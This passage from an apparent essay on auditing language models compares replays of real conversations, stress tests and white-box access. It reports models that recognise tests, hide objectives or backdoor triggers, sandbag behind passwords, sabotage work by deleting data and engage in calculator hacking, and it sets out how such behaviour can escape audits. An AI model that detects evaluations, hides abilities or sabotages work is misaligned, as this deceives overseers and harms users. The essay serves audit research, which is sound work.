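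These results considerably strengthen the deployment-distribution reply. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a conversation looks real. This realism is the trigger, and it is present in nearly every message from users but hardly ever in a conventional test. In the notation used earlier, δ is close to 1 and ε is close to 0. An auditor could run millions of artificial tests without seeing a failure, and the model would still misbehave constantly in deployment. Replays contain the trigger about as often as real use does. Because a model may behave differently on inputs that look like a test, an auditor has a reason to prefer realistic inputs even when looking for rare and serious failures.

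Similar percentages show that the detector flagged the two sources at about the same rate, but not that it would fail to tell a replay from the real thing if it saw both side by side. GPT-5.2 was also replaying its own conversations. In an actual forecast, the candidate reads earlier replies written by a different model, and a capable enough candidate might detect the difference.

GPT-5.2 is also no longer a very good guide to what models can notice. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi already considered GPT-6 Astra highly aware of being tested, including at times when the model didn't say so. If a model recognises a test silently, searching its chain of thought won't reveal it.

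Evaluation awareness doesn't always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this surprising and thinks that how a model interprets the purpose of the test may help explain it. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use.

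### Replays for auditors without private records

OpenAI can't hand its users' conversations to outside auditors, so its researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats with identifying details removed.

Williams and colleagues replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They also used the WildChat rates to predict which of two models would do better in a category, and were right 63.9% of the time. That is clearly better than chance, but not reliable enough for an auditor to depend on for any one category.

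Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and 19 categories. They found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat rates and real rates, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. An auditor could use such forecasts to tell common problems from rare ones, but not to check whether a rate had doubled. WildChat conversations brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly the rate seen in real use, even though WildChat users had been talking to models released years earlier.

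Sheahan and Carroll report forecast errors about 37 times as large for six categories they connect with agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) as for the other categories. The six include lying about tools, misrepresenting whether work is complete, and calculator hacking. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because they also report an average error of only 3.6 across the eight misalignment categories, which include all six. The two figures presumably use different kinds of average. A separate statistical measure also showed significantly worse forecasts for the six, so the forecasts probably were less accurate for those categories.

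A likely reason is that WildChat contains little work of this kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only says hello.

Outside auditors also have to grade replies without the chain of thought. In this larger comparison, hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misalignment categories from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to judge whether the model knew it was unsure.

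Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They gave each model 10,000 prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. They could compare the results for 11 of the models with scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long scenarios designed to bring out serious misbehaviour. Both methods ranked the same model as better in 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

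Sheahan and Carroll don't know why ordinary conversations rank models in nearly the same order as the Petri stress test does, so the agreement may not mean that ordinary conversations are enough. They think good behaviour in ordinary chats might extend to serious situations. But they also suggest that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case the agreement would be little evidence about serious failures. They also worry that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using OpenAI's o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 could share the same bias.

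### Simulating tools for agents

A chat can be replayed from its text alone, but an agent's work is harder to replay. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each of which reads or changes files, sends something over a network or depends on the result of an earlier call. By the time of the replay, the files have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would also risk causing the damage that the audit is meant to predict.

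Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools. When the candidate issues a command, the simulator makes up a plausible response. It can look at the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their responses, and read-only versions of network services. It can also run some commands on the copied code and return the real output. The simulator can even reproduce a broken connection that the original agent ran into, which may be important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

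They tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. A detector based on GPT-5.4 was given a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it picked the wrong one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all the extra information, the error rate was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both the simulator and the detector.

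When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions in this way, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in real internal use. This tested the simulator, because the inputs and the model stayed the same. Simulation is harder when a new model takes a different route through the task, because the original session is then less useful for working out how the tools would have responded. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but they did not publish a comparison with its behaviour after release, as they did for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT.

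OpenAI has since become more cautious about this part of the method. It now says deployment simulation has the same problems with evaluation awareness as fixed tests, because an inconsistent response from a simulated tool can reveal that the environment is artificial. As models get better at noticing these inconsistencies, they may detect a simulator that GPT-5.4 did not. The strong results on evaluation awareness in ChatGPT therefore can't be assumed to hold for agents.

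### How OpenAI uses the method, and who has checked it

Williams and colleagues present replays as a complement to stress tests, because replays are unlikely to catch very rare failures. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at failures that occur in about one in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, it relies on tests that people design for a particular danger. It also uses AI agents that keep changing a task to find situations where the model fails.

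According to the published safety report for GPT-5.4, OpenAI used the estimates from the replays mainly to check for regressions, and would have investigated further if the most safety-relevant categories had become substantially worse. The estimates also gave some further evidence that the release was unlikely to cause very large increases in bad behaviour. This limited use is sensible because the forecasts are usually within a factor of two but occasionally off by a factor of 20.

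Press coverage could make the results look better than they are. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% success rate (12 out of 13) but omits that the method failed to beat an assumption of no change and had a large error on calculator hacking.

No independent group seems to have published a replication by December 2026, and the most direct criticism comes from OpenAI. The nearest independent work is at the bank Nubank, where engineers test customer-service agents in simulated conversations before customers use them. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), batches of 100 simulated sessions took less than ten minutes and exposed failed tool calls and a setup that lacked the software to read them. The engineers value the simulations as a guide to development but don't expect them to reproduce real use perfectly, and they still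 rely on live evaluation before deciding what to deploy.

A proper replication would need another company's private conversations or access to OpenAI's. Access to OpenAI's has become a little more likely. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four outside organisations that study AI systems. These organisations will receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including unreleased versions of models, evaluation data and monitoring systems. Their first assessments focus on training and on use inside the company, so they may not test the ChatGPT forecasts.

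## The case for looking beyond the sample

Replayed conversations show what a model does with requests like the ones people have recently sent. Some auditors also want to find failures that no recent request would have exposed, and they usually argue that seeing only inputs and outputs is not enough for this. Casper and colleagues make the fullest case for wider access in the paper O'Neil was answering.

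### What wider access adds

An auditor with black-box access can prove that a model has a failure by producing it, but as Casper and colleagues point out, no finite number of good answers can rule out failures unless the auditor also assumes something about the model.

White-box access makes it easier to search for bad inputs. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether any opening phrase makes the tampered model name Quito as the capital of Peru. The auditor can use gradients to work out which changes to the input would make "Quito" more likely, and keep making them. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the gradients of openly available models, then trying the results on the closed ones. These searches often produce unintelligible strings that a human tester would be very unlikely to type. But a gradient search only works if a partly correct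 phrase already makes the failure slightly more likely, so it wouldn't help the auditor find "Quartz ledger:" if only the full phrase had any effect.

An auditor can also alter the model's activations directly, without having to find text that would produce them. If these alterations don't cause a failure, the auditor has stronger evidence that no input will. Casper and colleagues support this with studies of image models, in which resistance to attacks on the activations was associated with resistance to attacks on the inputs.

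A chatbot might, for example, pander to users' politics. A black-box auditor can only compare the answers it gives conservatives and liberals, and hope to have asked the right questions. A white-box auditor can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics on any question. Auditors may rarely get this useful evidence, because a language model has to represent what the user has said in order to answer. The classifier will therefore usually succeed, which shows only that pandering is possible.

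Developers train models not to use some harmful abilities, but a small amount of further training can bring those abilities back. Auditors can fine-tune the model themselves to find out what it would do if someone else did the same. Replaying last month's conversations can't show this, because the fine-tuned model that would cause the harm doesn't exist yet.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests, which they call outside-the-box access. This would be by far the easiest solution in the running example, because an auditor with the training data could count repeated openings and find "Quartz ledger:" in minutes. Other researchers have found hateful and child-abuse material in widely used public datasets this way, after earlier checks had missed it. But the auditor needs the real data, and someone who planted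 a backdoor is very unlikely to hand over the poisoned examples.

Casper and colleagues suggest guarding against leaks with an interface that lets auditors run white-box analyses without copying the weights, or with secure rooms on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors work under confidentiality contracts. Casper and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to build an interface that is both flexible and secure enough.

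### Two imaginary models

Two thought experiments show why black-box results need a supporting assumption. Suppose an auditor uses a fixed set of questions to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

In one case, the model answers every test question expertly, but it is only a look-up table with entries for just those questions. It would be useless to anyone who asked something else, so the auditor would be wrong to call it dangerous.

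In the other case, the model fails every question because one component detects inputs from the test and sends them to a harmless sub-model. All other inputs go to a part with extensive knowledge of weapons, so the auditor would be wrong to call the model safe.

Nobody thinks today's models work like this. But the test results fit both of these models perfectly, so an auditor who rules them out is relying on something else, such as knowledge of how developers train networks. The auditor may well be right to rely on it, but more tests can't replace it. A model that learned from one kind of data and did well on a second kind may still fail on a third. This limit also applies to Belrose and Pope's evidence that networks tend to generalise well, because it comes from particular networks and tasks.

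Random sampling largely answers both examples. Whoever builds the look-up table has to know the questions in advance. If the auditor draws fresh questions from real traffic after the model is finished, the table will have almost no entries for them. Similarly, the second model can't distinguish the test from real use when the test consists of real users' messages. The auditor still has to assume that later inputs will come from the same source as the sample, but this assumption about users is easier to check than one about how a neural network will respond to inputs unlike any it has received before.

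White-box auditors need assumptions too. If a pattern of activations accompanied deception in the examples they studied, they have to assume it still indicates deception on inputs they haven't tried.

### How wrong a passive auditor can be

Srivastava formalizes the worry about untested inputs as a theorem. In it, a safe model and an unsafe one give identical outputs on every input without the trigger. An auditor tests one of them, without knowing which, on m inputs drawn at random from a source with trigger rate ε, and must then estimate the model's average loss in deployment, where the trigger rate is δ. The right answers for the two models differ by δL, where L is again the difference in average loss between triggered and other inputs.

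With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of the m inputs contains the trigger. Both models then produce exactly the same evidence, and the auditor can only guess. An estimate below the midpoint between the two answers is off by at least δL/2 if the model is unsafe, and any other estimate is off by at least δL/2 if the model is safe. If the two models are equally likely, the auditor will be on the wrong side of the midpoint half the time. Multiplying these three quantities gives Srivastava's result. Whatever method the auditor uses, the expected error for at least one of the models is no less than

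(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose the trigger appears in one test input in ten million and in one deployment input in a hundred, and the auditor runs a million tests. Then ε = 10^-7, δ = 0.01 and m = 10^6. With L = 1, the bound is 0.0025 × 0.905, or about 0.0023, which is a large error when the two answers are only 0.01 apart. There is a 90% chance that none of the million tests contains the trigger, in which case the auditor can't use them to tell the two models apart.

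The mismatch between ε and δ accounts for nearly all of this. A sample of about 300 inputs drawn from deployment would have had a 95% chance of including the trigger. If the trigger rate were one in ten million in both the audit and deployment, the bound would be about 0.00000002. The theorem therefore gives a strong reason not to test on the wrong inputs, but much less reason to look beyond a sample that matches real use.

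The bound is also much smaller for auditors who choose their own queries. Srivastava's result for them assumes randomly scattered triggers, so it contains ε but not δ, and with these numbers it again comes to about 0.00000002. A trigger can be common in deployment and still escape an auditor who can send anything only if users' inputs reflect something the auditor doesn't know.

Srivastava's paper is a single-author preprint about worst cases. Its theorem assumes that the unsafe model leaks nothing outside the trigger, which isn't true of ordinary backdoors.

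### Whether a probe does better

Srivastava also has a theorem about white-box auditors, which at first seems to show that looking inside the model solves the problem. The auditor uses a probe, a classifier that uses the model's internal state to flag inputs that appear to contain the trigger. The probe's quality, γ, is the share of triggered inputs it flags minus the share of other inputs it wrongly flags. If it flags 95% of triggered inputs and 5% of the others, γ is 0.9.

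The auditor runs the probe on inputs from deployment and corrects the count for the probe's known errors. If it flags 5.9% of inputs, the estimated trigger rate is (0.059 − 0.05)/0.9, or 1%. The auditor then combines this rate with estimates of the average loss on triggered and untriggered inputs. Srivastava claims that the final estimate will be within r of the truth, with probability at least 1 − η, if the auditor has at least

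(18/(γ²r²)) ln(12/η)

inputs from deployment and as many from the test source. The trigger rate doesn't appear in this formula, so a rare trigger seems to be no harder to deal with than a common one.

However, this auditor has inputs from deployment, and the black-box auditor in the earlier theorem did not. Suppose the black-box auditor gets them too, and can score the harm done by each output. The average of those scores is already an estimate of the average loss in deployment. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that Srivastava also uses, the number of inputs needed is only

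ln(2/η)/(2r²).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, that is about 18,400 inputs, while the probe theorem requires about 1.2 million from each source. The advantage over the earlier black-box auditor comes from having the right inputs, so the theorem doesn't isolate the value of access to the model's internals.

The probe theorem also has a mathematical problem. If the trigger appears in 1% of inputs, and the loss is 1 on those inputs and 0 on the rest, the true average loss is 0.01. With the same probe as before, Srivastava's formulas converge on about −0.007 even if every input comes from deployment, which is impossible because the losses are never negative. The correction for the probe's mistakes doesn't account for most flagged inputs being false alarms when the trigger is rare. The published proof still contains an abandoned calculation and a remark about changing the theorem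 to match.

Probes could still help when an auditor can't judge the harm from the output, such as when a model slips a subtle flaw into a long program. Srivastava's theorem doesn't cover that case, because it assumes an auditor who measures the losses.

### Auditors searching for planted behaviour

Researchers have used auditing games to test the value of different kinds of access to a model. In these games, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could query the model but not see its weights or training data, did not. This result fits the argument for wider access, but it is weak evidence because only one team failed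 and the teams also differed in their members and methods.

Wide access does not guarantee success either. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same problem to an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and read activations. The agent solved it in only 13% of runs, partly because it tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

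In *AuditBench*, a much larger comparison, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

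The most successful tools were black-box. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. User sampling asks the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's reply. Each helped only when a second model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
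|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with prompts from a second model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a second model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling alone | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

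On the easiest group of models, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They lowered it slightly on models with the stronger training against confession. On the hardest group, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

One of the planted behaviours closely resembles a trigger, because the model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, and no white-box tool helped. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another when it used user sampling, in which the model writes the user's side of a conversation, with a second model writing the prompts. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up the clue. So a black-box auditor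 can sometimes get a model to reveal its trigger without guessing it or waiting for it to turn up in a sample.

White-box tools helped with some behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever somebody mentioned specific legislation, and ordinary chat exposed this in only 1 run of 16. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features people can interpret, raised that to 8 runs. A tool that describes activations in words raised it to 14, but two of the black-box tools reached 15.

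In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion. They trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. For example, one model gave advice suited to a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. In every setting, one of the best ways to uncover the secret was to start the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue. White-box techniques also helped, but less. The auditor knew in advance what kind of secret to look for, which made the task easier than a real audit.

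These results weaken the claim that auditors need to look inside the model, but they have two limitations. The tools that did best need more control over the input than an ordinary chat window offers, since customers usually can't remove the chat format or write the first words of the model's reply. The AuditBench comparison also left out one white-box method, comparing the suspect model with the original, which is how Khilar found "ledger". Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning identified the topic of the training data much better than agents that could only send prompts.

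Part of the difficulty is using what the tools reveal. In one case, a sparse autoencoder pointed to features about competitive programming, a topic close to the planted habit of faking solutions to impossible coding problems, but the agent followed up with generic questions about puzzles and code. Anthropic found a similar gap when it asked AI predictors to forecast a model's behaviour. Predictors that could examine the model's activations with one of three tools, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games, did no better than those that only read transcripts.

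### When the output gives nothing away

The UK AI Security Institute ran a game about sandbagging, or hiding an ability during tests, that was much harder for black-box auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability unless a password was present. The password for Cedar was a string of reserved tokens placed before the model's instructions, and the one for Oak was a list of tools indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

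The auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes for deception, but they could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and said that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar was in fact sandbagging, but it had learned to imitate the outputs of a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked honest. The auditors also gave a 95% chance of sandbagging to an honest model that was a copy of the small model they used for comparison, with extra layers that did nothing.

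The probes had pointed to Cedar in many tests, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on the results. They had some reason for doubt, because the red team's double negatives also triggered the probes.

The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores sharply, and the auditors' confidence that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. They also cleared one honest model, but they wrongly lowered their suspicion of Oak and finished with two correct verdicts out of five. They ran out of time to try the same training on the hacking tasks where Oak was hiding its ability. When the researchers later did so, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. Honest models sometimes improved too, by 10 points in one case, so a higher score doesn't prove sandbagging.

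The game tests whether auditors can detect hidden ability, rather than whether they can find a rare trigger. The auditors saw Cedar perform badly on nearly every task, but they couldn't see that it was capable of more. One training example was enough to unlock that ability, so customers who can fine-tune the model may unlock it by accident. This is a problem for the reply O'Neil might reasonably make, that a model which performs badly on every input it receives is, for practical purposes, a weak model.

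Taylor and colleagues warn that one team of auditors and ten models, including those from an easier trial game, are too few to estimate general success rates. In the trial game, the red team made little effort to hide the sandbagging. Black-box methods identified one of the two sandbagging models, raised moderate suspicion of the other and produced no false alarms.

Black-box methods also worked in a game at Anthropic, where nobody had trained the models to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The auditing tool Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 scenarios. Bowman, who ran the audit, then had two hours to identify the three saboteurs among five models, the other two of which were benign. He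 classified all five correctly.

This example shows what a search can find outside ordinary use. Two of the saboteurs committed blatant sabotage in fewer than 1% of replies on coding tasks from Anthropic's customers, and the saboteurs committed almost none on a separate set of general coding tasks. An auditor who sampled only the general tasks would probably have seen no reason for concern. Petri exposed the behaviour by generating work that looked as if it came from inside Anthropic. Somebody still had to think of testing that situation, which was easier because Anthropic was already worried about sabotage of its own research.

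Petri's automated summary identified only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had also collected clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations, many of which showed minor misbehaviour of other kinds, hid it. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most alarming scores. Auditors can trigger a rare failure and still miss it if they look only at averages.

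### Cars that recognised their test

One of the saboteurs reasoned about whether a suspicious request was real or a test. It had not learned to hide its behaviour from tests, but a more capable saboteur might learn to do so.

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in about 482,000 Volkswagen diesel cars detected official emissions tests. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The pollution controls worked fully during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

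Ordinary driving was in effect the trigger, so δ was close to 1 on the road and ε was close to 0 in the laboratory. With those values, Srivastava's bound stays close to L/4 for any practical number of tests.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in 2014 without reading any of the software. They used portable equipment to measure emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount and another 5 to 20 times. The result strongly favours sampling real use, since driving a few cars normally was enough to find what official tests had missed for years. Auditors can apply the same idea to language models by replaying real conversations.

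The road measurements did not show why the emissions were so high. For about a year, Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems and unexpected driving conditions were the cause. It recalled cars for a fix that made little difference. It admitted what the software did only when it became clear that regulators would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. O'Neil would leave the question of why to the engineers, but here the engineers worked for the company that had cheated. Regulators who could read the code might have settled the matter sooner.

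The road tests detected the high emissions because almost every journey triggered them. If the software had raised emissions only on a particular date, or on one journey in a million, the researchers would almost certainly have measured normal emissions.

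## How many failures a clean audit leaves possible

The Volkswagen road tests sampled real use, but too little of it to reveal a rare fault. Suppose an auditor tests a language model on n inputs drawn from exactly the distribution that users' inputs will come from, and every reply is fine. The model may still fail occasionally, and the auditor wants to know how often.

### The rule of three

If the model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independent inputs all pass is (1 − p)^n. The same formula gave the number of queries needed to find a trigger, but now the auditor knows n and wants p. The largest p that leaves a 5% chance of a clean audit satisfies

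(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if an audit tests n inputs and finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean inputs, the bound is one in 1,000, and after a million, it is three in a million. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such audits would find no failures. It is not the probability that this model's failure rate is below the bound.

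A failure rate of three in a million would mean about 3,000 failures over a billion uses. People query language models billions of times a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). Even at one billion a day, users would take only 86 seconds to send as many queries as a million-input audit tests.

The rule also holds only if the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Williams and colleagues found no new kinds of misbehaviour in an audit of about 700,000 conversations, for which the rule of three gives a bound of about one in 233,000. They claimed a weaker bound, one in 35,000, partly because their grader could miss failures.

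### Failures that users meet and auditors miss

Let M be the total number of uses. The probability that the audit misses a failure with rate p is about e^(−pn), and the probability that users meet it at least once is about 1 − e^(−pM). The table shows these probabilities for an audit of a million inputs and a billion uses.

| Failure rate | Chance that the audit misses it | Average failures in a billion uses | Chance that the audit misses it and users meet it |
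|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 10,000 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1 million | 37% | 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 99.99% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

The troublesome failure rates are between one over total use and one over audit size, which here means between one in a billion and one in a million. An auditor would probably have seen a failure much more common than that, and users will probably never meet one much rarer. OpenAI's example of a catastrophic failure once in ten million conversations is well inside this range.

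An average of one failure doesn't guarantee one, which is why the fifth row gives 63% rather than 100%. Angell and colleagues blur this distinction in a footnote about a model that fails on one in a million queries and receives a million a day. It would fail once a day on average, but it would have no failures on more than a third of days.

Aircraft software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is about one failure in ten billion hours. Seeing a single failure would take 1.1 million years on average with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000. These systems were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

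Language models are easier to test in bulk, because a developer can run thousands of copies in parallel and doesn't have to wait for a flight to end. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, had been about as pessimistic as Butler and Finelli. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they accepted that faster and cheaper computers had made much longer tests feasible. But they thought this moved the doubt to whether the test equipment behaves like the real system and whether the method for judging outputs is reliable. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was wrong because the test setup didn't behave like the real system, and replaying more conversations would not have corrected it.

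Littlewood and Strigini also objected that people had cited their paper as setting a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is affordable. If a hospital will consult a model 10,000 times before replacing it, a million clean inputs are plenty, because by the rule of three the model would average at most 0.03 failures over its life.

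### The chance that the next uses all go well

The rule of three gives a limit, not a forecast. To calculate the chance that the next m uses will all go well, an auditor has to start with some belief about the failure rate before the audit, which statisticians call a prior. Suppose every rate from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. The chance that n inputs all pass is then the average of (1 − p)^n over all values of p:

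∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1).

Likewise, the chance that n + m inputs all pass is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by the chance for the first n gives the chance that the next m inputs pass, once the first n have passed:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After a million clean conversations, the chance of another clean million is about one half. The chance of a clean billion is about 0.1%.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same even odds for software that runs continuously. After t₀ hours without a failure, an observer who started with no knowledge of the software's reliability should assign a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to another t hours without one. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without a failure before giving even odds to a billion more.

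Starting with more confidence helps, but then most of the final confidence comes from the starting belief rather than the test. In one of the paper's examples, a system needs an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the testers have time for only 1,000. For a clean test to be enough, an observer with the prior the paper describes has to start with a 45.8% belief that the system will last a million hours, and the test adds the remaining points, about four.

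A developer could use the even odds to plan a gradual release. If a model has handled n uses without a failure, the rule of three gives an average of no more than three failures in the next n. If the developer let total use double after each stage without a failure, that limit would stay at three, and ten doublings would take total use from a million to about a billion. This plan works only if someone can spot failures in real use. Retraining the model to fix a failure also sets the count back, because a fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix.

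### Allowing for a rate of exactly zero

A uniform prior is very pessimistic, because it implies an average failure rate of 50% before the audit and only a one-in-a-million chance that the rate is below one in a million. Few people would believe that about a chatbot from a competent developer. The prior also assigns zero probability to the model never failing in the way the auditor fears. If the auditor fears a planted phrase like "Quartz ledger:" and nobody planted one, the rate of such failures is exactly zero.

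Suppose the auditor puts half the prior on a rate of exactly zero and spreads the other half evenly from 0 to 1. The chance that n inputs all pass becomes ½ + ½ × 1/(n + 1), and the chance that the next m also pass is

[1 + 1/(n + m + 1)] / [1 + 1/(n + 1)].

For a million clean conversations and a billion further uses, this is 0.999999. With the same data, the chance of a failure somewhere in the next billion uses falls from 99.9% under the uniform prior to about one in a million under the new prior.

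The second answer is as suspicious as the first because its prior assumes that a model either never fails or almost certainly fails often enough for a million tests to expose it. Under that assumption, a model that passes the audit almost certainly never fails. But someone who plants a trigger chooses a rare one so that tests will miss it. Suppose the auditor instead divides the prior evenly between a failure rate of zero and a rate of one in ten million. A flawed model would pass the audit 90% of the time, so a clean result would raise the probability of a zero failure rate only from 50% to 52.5%.

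| Belief about the failure rate before the audit | Chance of no failure in a billion uses, after a million clean inputs |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.1% |
| Spread evenly over powers of ten, from one in a trillion to 1 | 48% |
| Half on zero, half on one in ten million | 52.5% |
| Half on zero, half spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 99.9999% |

An auditor who reports only that a million inputs were clean has therefore left out most of the argument.

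Evidence about how a model was built, or how it works inside, can fill some of this gap because it affects how likely the failure rate is to be zero. An auditor might search the fine-tuning data for repeated openings and find none, or compare the model's weights with the original's by Khilar's method. Suppose the failure rate is either zero or one in ten million, and the auditor starts out 50% sure that it is zero. The auditor would need about 29 million clean conversations to become 95% sure. A search of the training data might justify the same confidence in an afternoon, if the developer has handed over the real data.

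Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, argue for estimating the chance that a program is perfect. A program with a 90% chance of being perfect has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long people use it. A low failure rate gives no such guarantee. They imagine a critical system in a million cars, each making 300 trips a year for ten years. Even if the system fails only once in a billion trips, the chance of completing all three billion trips without a failure is 5%.

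High confidence in perfection, however, is hard to justify. Bertolino and Strigini find a 90% claim plausible for a very simple program that has been checked with great care, or for one narrow kind of failure that has been ruled out by proof. They give popular word processors a negligible chance of being free of defects. A language model is even less likely to be free of failures, because it usually picks its words partly at random, so even a very strange reply may have some tiny probability. No auditor could sensibly claim that a chatbot never makes a mistake, but the claim that nobody planted a trigger in it during fine-tuning is narrow enough to have a real chance of being true.

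A good track record provides only limited assurance. If a company's last ten models all had no hidden triggers, and an auditor began with a uniform prior on the company's success rate, the probability that the next model also has none is 11/12, or about 92%. Littlewood and Strigini applied this formula to methods of building software and thought even its modest estimates were probably too high, because a new product may differ from the old ones. Someone also has to establish that the ten earlier models had no triggers, which poses the same problem for each of them as for the new model.

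In 2011 they complained that the field had wasted two decades by not recording how well its methods worked. For instance, nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. They also criticised safety standards that translate good practice directly into a failure rate. In their view, good practice is evidence that a program might be perfect, but gives no information about how often an imperfect program fails.

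That last point is a reason to keep testing even when the evidence for perfection is strong. Bertolino and Strigini use the example of the Ariane 5 rocket to show that a single realistic test can be worth running. The rocket's guidance system had a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission, and one realistic test either reveals such a defect or rules it out.

### Extrapolating from near misses

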